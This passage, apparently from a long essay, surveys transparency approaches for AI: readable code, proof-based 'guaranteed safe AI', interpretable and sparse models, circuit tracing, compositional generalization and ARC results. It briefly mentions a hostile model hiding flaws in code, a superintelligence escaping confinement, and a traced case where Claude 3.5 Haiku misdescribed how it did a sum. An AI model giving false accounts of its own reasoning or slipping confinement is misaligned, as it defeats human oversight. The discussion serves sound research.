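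Long programs still have an advantage over networks. Suppose a social media company's code contained a line that showed one ethnic group's posts to fewer people. Investigators could find the line and the person who wrote it. If the same bias came from a network's weights, there would be no such line, and the company could blame the algorithm. A very long program is therefore transparent in a useful but limited sense, because people can answer specific questions about it, such as whether it ever reads a customer's address, even if nobody can predict everything it will do.

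This is less reassuring if the model writing the code might be hostile, since it could put a flaw where nobody thinks to look. Segerie and Gédéon would confine the model to a laboratory, have other models review its work, test each module and release only code that has passed an audit. They also assume, as a working hypothesis, that they can neglect the possibility of deep deception.

### Proofs about a model of the world

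Mathematical proof can greatly reduce what people have to read. A proof assistant contains a small program, called the kernel, that checks every step of a proof. If people trust the kernel, they don't have to trust or understand whatever found the proof. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2013. According to a transcript published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he said he would not care what produced a proof, as long as it wasn't a hostile superintelligence that could escape its confinement.

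In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others used the name "guaranteed safe AI" for designs with three parts. Engineers write a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification, which defines acceptable behaviour. A verifier then checks a proof or certificate that the system meets the specification in that world model.

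For example, suppose an opaque neural network controls the outflow of a water tank ten metres deep. If x is the water level, d the inflow and u the outflow, all in metres, then the level one minute later is

x′ = x + d − u

In the world model, d is never more than 1. The specification requires that x never exceed 10. If the level is 9 or below, it can't exceed 10 a minute later, even with no outflow. If it is between 9 and 10 and the network releases at least 1 metre, the level can't rise. So the verifier only has to check that the network always releases at least 1 metre when the level is between 9 and 10. If it does, and the tank starts at 10 or below, the tank will never overflow, and nobody needs to know how the network works to prove this.

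However, a storm may bring an inflow of 1.5 metres a minute. The level could then rise from 9 to 10.5 metres in one minute and flood the site, even though the proof is correct. Segerie and Gédéon consider proofs unreliable because they depend on a world model that has to be very detailed and extremely close to reality. They also think readable code should be orders of magnitude easier to produce than proofs. To reduce the risk from an inaccurate world model, Ammann's programme includes software that would compare observations with the model while the system runs and warn the operators as soon as the inflow exceeded 1 metre a minute.

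Of the three proposals, this one relies most on theory and compositional design. Ammann wants a common mathematical language that can describe electronics, physical processes, chance events and neural networks, and combine these descriptions so that engineers can reason about the whole. People would then concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions, because the rest of the argument depends on them. But it is hard to imagine a world model for an assistant that might do almost anything. The method is more plausible as a way for a general AI to produce narrow systems with guarantees, such as a controller or a firewall.

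### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded such work since mid-2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme initially aimed to show that advanced AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees. The agency hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". It also planned to pay a team to develop AI models that could use the programme's tools.

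In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained why he had cancelled that last part. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon emerge without ARIA's help. He would probably not have chosen any of the teams that applied. Ammann, the current director, writes that the £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools instead. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

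ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the correctness of production-grade software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page. These projects should test this better than AI-written proofs in mathematics do. AlphaProof and similar systems can already produce machine-checked proofs, but a theorem already states what must be proved. For a phone, someone has to decide what "secure" means, write it down correctly, and update the proof whenever the software changes.

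### Trading legibility for capability

Critics object that developers routinely give up legibility to gain capability. Stockfish's developers added a neural network in 2020 to make it stronger, and OpenAI's harness for GPT-6 Astra hid the model's reasoning and did better at the ARC games. In both cases, people chose the stronger system over a more readable version that worked.

Conjecture replied that anyone who gives up legibility has abandoned its plan, and that whether society allows illegible systems is a political question, not a technical one. This concedes most of the objection, because it implies that legible systems will lose unless governments intervene. A critic answered that the plan cannot rely on governance because the boundary between legible and illegible systems is too vague and the incentive to cross it is too strong. Segerie and Gédéon also want a multinational agreement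 to keep powerful AI inside laboratories. They admit that the world does not seem to be heading towards one, but think coordination would be necessary even without their plan.

Ammann's case depends less on everyone's restraint. She argues that when society cannot verify what AI produces, it suffers security failures and organisations are afraid to adopt useful applications. She expects the benefits in fields such as balancing an electricity grid to reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year. An operator liable for blackouts may therefore pay for a system with guarantees even if an opaque one performs slightly better. This is the most promising of the replies, but it applies only where failures are expensive for the buyer and gives a laboratory racing towards AGI little reason to slow down.

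### Helping the wrong people

If understanding does speed progress, what safety researchers learn could help careless developers build AGI. At the 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser asked whether researchers could work on safety in public, given that "you can use FAI knowledge to build AGI". (FAI, or friendly AI, was MIRI's term for advanced AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest.) Yudkowsky added that only about a tenth of the work on such a system concerned its goals. The rest was building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard, which would presumably interest people who didn't care about those goals.

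This worry partly conflicts with Muehlhauser's view that a kluge was probably the fastest route to AGI. If so, a developer in a hurry has little use for a complete, rigorous design but can still borrow pieces of one. Yang and Hu's rules for choosing learning rates, for example, help any laboratory that wants to train large opaque models.

Karnofsky was more optimistic. He expected people to cooperate and take care once they recognised a technology as dangerous, and he suggested checking this against historical cases. He wanted MIRI to persuade AI academics to work on the problem and to be careful with the results. According to MIRI's summary, he and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

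In 2023, researchers had a similar argument about interpretability. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, supported the research but thought people should keep private any findings that could significantly advance AI capabilities. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan preferred to publish most work by default and consider the risky exceptions case by case. Publishing lets others find mistakes and attracts newcomers to a small field, but nobody can withdraw a finding once a competitor has used it.

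The design of H3 had recently drawn on Anthropic's published interpretability work. The practical gain was modest, but this one case offers little reassurance, because a deeper understanding of networks might be much more useful to people who want to build more capable ones.

A publication's effect on safety depends on whether it speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the development of AGI. Suppose safety researchers need ten more years and AGI is twelve years away, which leaves two years to spare. A paper that shortens the safety research by two years and brings AGI forward by one increases the margin to three years. If it brings AGI forward by three years instead, the margin falls to one. Nobody knows how to measure these effects, so people who agree on the principle can still disagree about almost any paper.

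The three groups made different choices about sharing their work. Conjecture withheld most technical details in 2023 because other developers were racing to build AGI. Segerie and Gédéon published their prototype, although they listed faster capability growth among their concerns. They regarded the plan as a long shot and were not yet too worried. Dalrymple went furthest, saying that ARIA would release its tools as open source so that leading AI companies could use them to improve their models' formal reasoning. He pointed out that it is harder for a model to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because the model has to prove that its code is right in every case. Better models would then make the tools more valuable, which he called a "win-win".

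He may be right if skill at writing proofs stays fairly narrow, because it would then mainly make verification easier. If that skill carries over to reasoning in general, ARIA's tools will also help companies train more capable models whose inner workings nobody can understand.

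## What transparency costs in capability

Segerie and Gédéon divided a flower recogniser into readable pieces, and it made three times as many mistakes as an ordinary network. Their experiment was tiny, and other researchers estimate that transparency requires anywhere from no extra computation to a thousand times more. The estimates differ mainly because the researchers used different kinds of data and wanted to read different amounts of the system.

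### Rudin's argument that there is often no price

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a "myth" that accurate models must be hard to interpret. She meant mainly structured data, which come as tables whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age. On such data, she wrote, neural networks and much simpler models often don't differ significantly in accuracy.

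Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether police will arrest a defendant again, based on more than 130 factors. The CORELS algorithm learned a list of three rules from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list's rates of correct and mistaken predictions are similar to those of COMPAS. The longer COMPAS questionnaire also gives clerks more chances for error. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

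CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth adding, so the designer explicitly chooses how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. Finding the best list is hard, and checking every possible one could take impractically long. CORELS solved the Florida case in under a minute because its designers had proved theorems that rule out most lists in advance. Rudin accepts that interpretable models often take more expertise and computation to build, so on her account the main drawback of transparency is the extra effort.

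She also thinks that transparency can improve accuracy. She helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid from records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms performed within 1% of each other. The team gained much more by reading its models, because this exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how people had collected them. This supports Steinhardt's 2013 claim that debugging and understanding go together.

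Rudin criticised a graph in a DARPA funding announcement that showed accuracy rising as methods became harder to explain. The graph had no data behind it and no units on its axes. The graph in MIRI's 2013 survey did show real methods. Rudin also thought it unfair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network and attribute the difference in accuracy to readability.

She argues that the trade-off is missing because limited data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model, and choosing that model loses at most a little accuracy.

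### Why language and images may be different

The Rashomon set is probably large when the outcome is hard to predict. Suppose the Florida records leave out so much about people's lives that no model could be right more than 70% of the time. A rule list and a neural network can then both get close to that limit. Whether a repaired program passes its tests depends much less on chance, so a very good system can succeed almost every time while a mediocre one does far worse. There may be few systems close to the best, and no particular reason for any of them to be readable. Even for structured data, Rudin only suspected that Rashomon sets are large, because very different algorithms so often perform alike.

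Images and text also lack the ready-made features found in tables. In a table of defendants, age means the same thing in every row, but the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself, and the meaning of "bank" depends on the words around it. Someone has to construct meaningful features first, or a network has to learn them, as Krizhevsky's did. Rudin agreed that deep learning brings major gains in vision and that a short list of pixels would explain nothing.

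Her answer was to define interpretability separately for each field. She described networks by Chen, Li and colleagues that classify birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. If the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-colored sparrows, the network adds up the weighted similarities and predicts that species. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones the team built them from. A person can see which comparisons determined the prediction, but not how the network calculated that two heads are similar. The method also needs a fixed list of categories, which a general assistant does not have.

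### Networks made mostly of zeros

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make a language model fully interpretable. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with almost all of the weights set to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, reducing the number kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

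The team then looked for the parts responsible for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. Their pruning procedure attaches a switch to every neuron and channel, then adjusts the switches to leave as few on as possible while keeping the error on the task low. It holds each switched-off part at its average value. The target error corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The parts still switched on, with the connections between them, form the circuit for that task. When the researchers switched off only the circuit, the rest of the model did the task badly.

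The quotation-mark circuit has twelve parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention component in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit checks how deeply lists are nested, which determines how many closing brackets the code needs. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. But two brackets average 0.1 over 20 words and only 0.01 over 200, so the researchers predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists. This is the kind of prediction that a well-founded design allows. The model did fail, and ordinary models of similar ability made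 the same mistake.

The sparse models had circuits about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Better software could recover some of this, since many neurons currently do nothing. But graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on other calculations, which usually include those with scattered weights. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to bring each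 weight to the right place. Gao and colleagues concluded that these models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

Later work has mostly confirmed the gain in readability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reported that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. However, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cautions that researchers can draw different conclusions about circuits depending on how they extract and compare them.

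### Labelled concepts before the output

A network loses much less capability if only its last step is made readable. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first estimates how strongly each of a set of named concepts applies to the input, and a simple weighted sum of these estimates gives the answer. The designer has to choose the concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, explains that they often lose accuracy because the bottleneck can discard useful information that the chosen concepts don't cover. The airport assistant had the same problem when its interface left out how the traveller sounded.

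In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) largely avoided this loss of accuracy when sorting texts into categories. They asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each category, which gave 208 to 476 concepts per dataset, and used a separate language model to score how closely each text matched each concept. A network learned to reproduce the scores, and a final layer learned to choose a category by adding up a few of them. On four datasets, the resulting model's accuracy ranged from 0.55 percentage points below an ordinary network's to 0.28 points above it.

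The result depends on a somewhat questionable correction step. Before training, Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different category from the text. If a film review praises the acting but condemns the film and is labelled "negative", the correction sets the score for "great acting" to zero, even though the review mentions it. The network may then learn to use its concept scores partly as a sign of the category. Without the correction, accuracy was between about one and five points below the ordinary network's.

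In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a much larger model of this kind with eight billion parameters. It generates text by filling in missing words, one block at a time. In its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company said that it could trace any word the model generates to the model's input, to concepts people understand and to its training data.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how the concepts work. Software extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). After the main network has processed a text, an extra module splits its internal vector h into three vectors that add up to it:

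h = k + u + ε

Here k comes from the labelled concepts, u from a much larger number of concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is whatever remains. If W is the vector for a possible next word, that word's score is

h · W = k · W + u · W + ε · W

so anyone can see exactly how much each concept added. People can also raise or lower a concept while the model is running. This needs some care, because simply subtracting a concept for publishing made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely, and the team had to add a rule that only lowers scores.

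The split is exact but less informative than it sounds. Suppose the labelled concepts add 0.5 to a word's score, the unlabelled ones 3.0 and the remainder 0.3. The researchers' measure of how much the concepts explain would be 3.5 / 3.8, or 92%, although the labelled concepts account for only 13%. The module also does not show why the main network activated a concept, since the billions of weights before it are as opaque as in any other model. The link to training data is weaker still, because it comes from a search for similar passages, which Madsen and colleagues describe as a proxy for influence and not a causal account.

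One objection to *Steerling-8B*, raised in a forum post, is that training a model to match concept labels could make it appear interpretable without those concepts causing its decisions. The labelled concepts do affect the output, because the score formula includes them. But the model could learn to store other information in them, so that the "mortgage" concept also encodes the writer's mood, for example. Madsen and colleagues call this leakage and try to limit it by often substituting the correct labels during training.

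Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the concepts and how much from the shorter training.

### Turning the penalty into a delay

Because laboratories keep using more computation, a method that needs more of it will reach a given level later. If the computation available grows g-fold each year and a transparent method needs P times as much as an opaque one, the delay in years is

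ln P / ln g

If the computation used for the largest training runs grows 5-fold each year, and better algorithms triple what each unit of computation achieves each year, the combined growth is 15-fold a year. The table adds a case in which growth slows to 2-fold.

| Yearly growth | Delay with a 100-fold penalty | Delay with a 1,000-fold penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold, from more computation alone | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
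| 15-fold, with better algorithms too | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 2-fold, if growth slows | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |

A delay of 1.7 years is about the time between GPT-4 and o1. Someone who fears opaque AGI might accept that delay, but few companies would choose to sell models that far out of date. A company can overcome the training penalty by waiting and spending more, but a sparse model would still cost 100 to 1,000 times as much per answer as an opaque model of equal ability.

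The 15-fold row applies only if new algorithms help transparent models as much as opaque ones. If they help only opaque models, the delay for a 100-fold penalty starts at 2.9 years and grows by about eight months for every year of progress. This is a risk because most researchers design improvements for ordinary networks and the chips that run them.

All of these figures also assume that the penalty stays the same as models grow, but there is reason to doubt this for weight-sparse models. Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still described this as a challenge. Training also calculates a change for every weight, including the zeros, and then discards nearly all of these changes. If one weight in 1,000 survives, training calculates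 about 1,000 changes for each one it keeps. If larger models have to be ten times sparser to stay readable, that number rises tenfold. However, nobody has fully optimised the method, and Gao and colleagues think there is considerable room for improvement.

If the penalty doubled every year while computation grew 5-fold, the transparent laboratory's useful computation would grow only 2.5-fold a year. The laboratory would keep falling further behind, so its delay would have no fixed length.

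The evidence on labelled concepts is more encouraging. Madsen and colleagues trained two types of language model, with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. They found a small penalty that did not change with scale. The module makes up 89% of a model with ten million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B, because the list of concepts stays the same while the rest of the network grows. If 4% more parameters meant 4% more computation, the formula would give a delay of about nine days at 5-fold growth.

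Their curves also predicted Steerling-8B's error to within 0.11 nats, or about 12% in the probability the model gives to the right word. The curves are less reliable when extended to much more computation. For models that predict the next word, the fitted error with unlimited computation was 1.19 with concepts and 1.86 without, which would mean that adding a restriction eventually makes the model much better. Madsen and colleagues expect the true long-run improvement to be slower than the fit suggests, because the fixed list of concepts takes up so much of the smallest models and makes them unusually poor. The curves therefore support a modest loss of capability up to eight billion parameters but provide little evidence about the largest models.

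### Reading a network after training

Transparency would not reduce capability if researchers could interpret an ordinary network after training. The best-known attempt to do this is circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025 and applied to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A transformer has layers between its attention steps that process information at each word. The researchers trained a substitute for these layers. It has millions of features, but only a few are active at a time, so a person can often work out what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas.

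They then chose a prompt, such as a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and recorded what the original model did. They fixed the attention pattern as it was in that run and added a correction wherever the substitute failed to match the model. With these fixed, one feature's influence on a later one is the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from the Texas feature, 3 × 1 = 3 from a feature for naming capitals, and 1 from the corrections. The two features then explain five sixths of its input.

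They drew all of these influences as a graph, removed the ones that hardly affected the answer, and grouped similar features. The graph for this prompt showed that "Dallas" activated Texas, and that Texas and "capital" together produced "Austin". To test this explanation, they replaced the Texas features in the original model with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Ameisen and colleagues found that the substitute chose the same next word as the original model only about half the time. With the full method, including the corrections, they reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These prompts were short, and even a successful graph left out part of the computation. Gao and colleagues point out that the method does not fully explain why the model attends to some tokens rather than others. The general connections between features are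 also noisy, so researchers have to trace each prompt separately. In a follow-up, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic made some progress on attention, but the circuits they found were usually not simple.

The successful cases can still reveal things that questioning the model would not. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one. This mismatch between its explanation and its arithmetic is a more basic problem than the gradual loss of readable chains of thought.

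Madsen and colleagues doubt that such methods can be reliable, because nobody trained the original model to make the explanations valid. For example, researchers may be able to read a fact from a network's activity even though the network never uses it. A good way to check is to change the activity and watch the output, as researchers did in the Dallas experiment and when they edited the taxi's recorded position. But the taxi researchers knew they were looking for a map of Manhattan, and nobody has a corresponding map of what a general model knows.

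Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott questioned the goal itself in a 2025 essay. They called mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover a network's steps from its internals, a "misguided quest" and doubted that people could compress such a complex system into an explanation they can understand. Gao and colleagues, who work on interpretability, also wrote that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

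They nevertheless suggest using transparent models, which need more compute, to study ordinary opaque ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the internal activity of the two. In the sparse model they found the channel that records whether a piece of text opened with a single or double quotation mark. When they changed it from double to single and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar experiment on how a line of code ends had a weaker effect.

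Building such a copy of a whole frontier model would be far too expensive, so Gao and colleagues propose training one only on a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception. The ordinary model would keep all its abilities, and the 100-fold or 1,000-fold penalty would apply only to the part people most need to read. They have tried the bridges only on models with a few layers and on simple tasks such as closing a quotation.

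## Whether compositional ability needs compositional design

A general intelligence has to combine what it knows in new ways, because most situations a person meets are new mixtures of familiar things. Researchers call this ability compositional generalization. If opaque networks could never learn it, readable parts would be worth even a 100-fold penalty.

Compositional ability concerns how a system behaves, whereas compositional design concerns how people built it. A pocket calculator has both. Its makers joined circuits that add single digits and pass on the carry, so it can add two numbers that nobody has added before. A child who has learned column addition can do the same, although nobody designed the parts of her brain. The dispute is about whether a trained network can also gain compositional ability without compositional design.

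### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn set the terms of this dispute in 1988 with *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which attacked connectionism, the view that the mind is a neural network. Their best-known argument starts from systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts consist of parts, as sentences do, because the second thought only rearranges the parts of the first. But a network could have one unit that stands for "John loves Mary" and no unit for the reverse. Some networks might have both, but connectionism did not explain why every human mind should.

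They made a similar point about inference. From "John went to the store and Mary went to the store", anyone can infer that Mary went to the store. A system that handles sentences by their structure needs only one rule to do this for every sentence of the form "A and B". The networks of the time learned from how often things occurred together, so whether they drew the inference depended on which examples they had been trained on.

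Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences with a finite brain. Connectionists replied that this ability is overrated, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed this difficulty on limited memory, because people do better when they have more time or a pencil and paper. Adding memory to a conventional computer doesn't require changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes what it computes.

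Other connectionists built networks with more internal structure. *Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma these networks faced. A network fails as a theory of the mind if it cannot explain systematicity, but if it explains it by containing sentence-like representations, it only implements the theory that connectionists wanted to replace.

That is a problem for a psychologist but hardly for an engineer. If training produced a network that worked like a symbol system, nobody would have had to design the symbols. The memory argument is also weaker than it used to be, because a transformer accepts texts of varying length and can write down intermediate results, much as a person uses pencil and paper, without any change to its weights. So for AGI the question is whether training reliably produces systematic behaviour, and researchers can test that.

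### The "jump" test

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands that a network has to translate into actions. For example, "jump left twice" becomes turn left, jump, turn left, jump. Lake and Baroni tried many recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and were then the usual choice for translation. When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right.

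They then trained networks on the word "jump" alone and on every combination of the other verbs, including "walk twice" and "run around left". The test commands combined "jump" with the same familiar words. A program with rules such as "for *x* twice, do *x* and then do *x* again" would get them all right, but the best network managed 1.2%. In another test, networks trained on commands of up to 22 actions were tested on commands that needed 24 or more, and the best scored 20.8%.

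The networks' internal vectors help to explain the failure. The vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", with a cosine similarity of 0.73 to "look". The closest command to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15, so the network had not learned that jumping is the same sort of thing as running. It did much better on "turn left", with 90.3% accuracy, although that command also appeared only on its own in training. The action of turning left, however, was part of many other training commands, such as "walk left".

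After the networks had seen eight combinations with "jump", they got 38.3% of the others right, and after 32 they got 88.4%. They could learn to use the new verb, but they needed far more examples than a person would.

One objection is that the networks behaved reasonably. In the training data "jump" never occurs with another word, so a learner that relies on frequencies may conclude that it cannot be combined with others. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response to Lake and Baroni, questioned whether success on SCAN would show strong generalization. Still, people do generalize in such cases, and a little built-in structure helped networks do so too. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported that a network designed to process the arrangement of words separately from their meanings did substantially better than other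 recurrent networks.

### Teaching a network to combine

Lake and Baroni later got the same ability from an ordinary transformer by changing how they trained it. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they gave the network a long series of small puzzles, each with its own randomly generated rules. Each puzzle contains some worked examples and a new instruction. The examples might show what "jump", "jump twice" and "skip" mean, and the network has to work out "skip twice". Memorising what a word means doesn't help with the next puzzle, so the network can succeed only by reading the meanings from the examples and combining them.

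They compared this network with 25 people who learned a made-up language from 14 examples and then followed ten new instructions. The people gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. These figures are close partly because the training puzzles included the kinds of wrong answers people give, at about the rate people give them. The best version of the network was always right when it gave its most probable answer. On SCAN's "jump" test and a similar set of tasks, this kind of training brought error rates below 1%. These tests used new words and new word combinations but not new sentence structures.

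This is strong evidence that a network can behave compositionally without symbols or modules built for that purpose. But people still decided that the network should learn to combine things, and they wrote the program that generated suitable puzzles. Brooks made the same complaint about image classifiers, whose designers had moved their knowledge into the data. Ordinary text may contain many puzzles of this kind, since writers often define a term once and then use it in new ways. But such text was not enough in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 did worse than people at the made-up language, according to a university press release by James Devitt.

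### Long multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could carry out a long procedure made of simple steps. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. The team then trained the earlier GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised, but failed on larger ones. Training it on step-by-step working did not solve this, and neither did continuing one run long after its accuracy had levelled off.

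A model that knew the method but made occasional slips would get gradually worse as the numbers grew. A sudden failure beyond the practised sizes suggests that it had not learned the method. Dziri and colleagues found that the models had learned shortcuts. In 347 × 268, the last digit of the answer must be 6, because 7 × 8 is 56. The first digit is probably 9, because 35 × 27 is 945. A model can therefore produce a plausible number that starts with 9 and ends with 6 without multiplying anything in between. (The answer is 92,996.)

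Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers might be inherently limited at compositional tasks such as multiplication unless they had help, for example from a separate planning module. Today's agents can more simply call a calculator, which gives the right answer for numbers of any practical size. But the network itself may still be unable to multiply, and the compositional part is a conventional program that somebody designed.

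### More data or more varied data

Laboratories hope that scale will make such remedies unnecessary. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested this on images in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* by varying the amount of data separately from its variety. Networks learned to recognise new combinations of concepts when they had seen a wide range of combinations, but more data without that variety did not help. With enough variety, networks learned to represent each combination as a sum of vectors, one for each concept.

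It is easy to see why sums help. If the vector for a red cube is "red" plus "cube", then

red cube = red sphere − blue sphere + blue cube

so a network that has seen the three objects on the right can work out the one on the left. With ten colours and ten shapes there are 100 combinations, but 19 well-chosen ones are enough to determine the rest. Uselis and colleagues proved that this structure allows perfect generalization from few combinations. However, two widely used vision models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance but far from perfectly, which suggests that ordinary training had produced the structure only in part.

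Sums also don't record who does what to whom, a weakness Fodor and Pylyshyn would have recognised. "John" plus "loves" plus "Mary" gives the same total as "Mary" plus "loves" plus "John", so a network needs some way to mark who does the loving, such as one vector for John as lover and another for John as loved. Colour and shape don't raise this problem, so success with them is little evidence of success with relations.

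### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The best-known test of combining familiar ideas in new ways is ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet published in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use simple ideas such as "largest", "inside" and "mirror image", but each task combines them differently, so memorised answers are little use. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had reached 75.7%. ARC-AGI-2, with harder tasks in the same format, followed in March 2025, and scores on it started in single digits.

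Many of the stronger entries in 2025 relied on what *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls a refinement loop, which repeatedly improves a program or a model in response to feedback. In one such loop, a language model proposes a program and ordinary software checks it exactly against the examples. Suppose each of three example outputs shows only the largest shape from its input, moved to the bottom of the grid. The model writes a program that does this, and the software runs it on the example inputs. Two of the results match the example outputs, but in the third, a hole in the shape should have turned red. The model adds a step that fills holes with red, all three results match, and the software runs the program on the test grid.

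*ARCANA* (2026) builds in more structure, with separate agents for describing the grid, proposing rules, executing them and revising them, and a learned controller that coordinates the four. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of 82 papers, every system that scored above 70% on ARC-AGI-1 generated several candidate rules, adapted itself to each task and systematically used altered copies of the examples.

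| System | Method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman's | A language model writes and revises instructions in plain words | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| Pang's | A language model builds programs from a library it can reuse | 77.1% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One commercial model from Google | 98% | 77% |

According to the survey, the steep drop in the first two rows was a sign of a shared fundamental limit. It cited the score of only 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro as evidence that neither scaling nor a year of improvements had removed that limit. But that score was nearly twice Berman's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much higher in early 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than the specialised systems on ARC-AGI-1, at $0.52 a task against $8.42 for Berman's. By September, OpenAI listed a score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for GPT-6 Astra.

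So in about a year, the leading systems went from ones built around a model to write programs to single models. These models reason at length and may try and reject several rules before answering, as the refinement loop did explicitly. The results count against the view that people must design the modules, but they are compatible with the view that some kind of search is necessary, as Sutton would also expect.

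High scores could also come partly from coverage, since anyone can generate thousands of similar puzzles and train on them. That kind of variety helped in Uselis and colleagues' experiments. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 were on average 10.8% lower on tasks that ARC Prize withholds than on public ones, though only 11 of the 82 papers reported both. When ARC Prize switched from grid puzzles to games in ARC-AGI-3, the best model initially scored 0.5%. Astra's later success at the games makes a permanent barrier unlikely, but the low initial score suggests that the ability did not transfer to the new format straight away.

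### Built-in symbols

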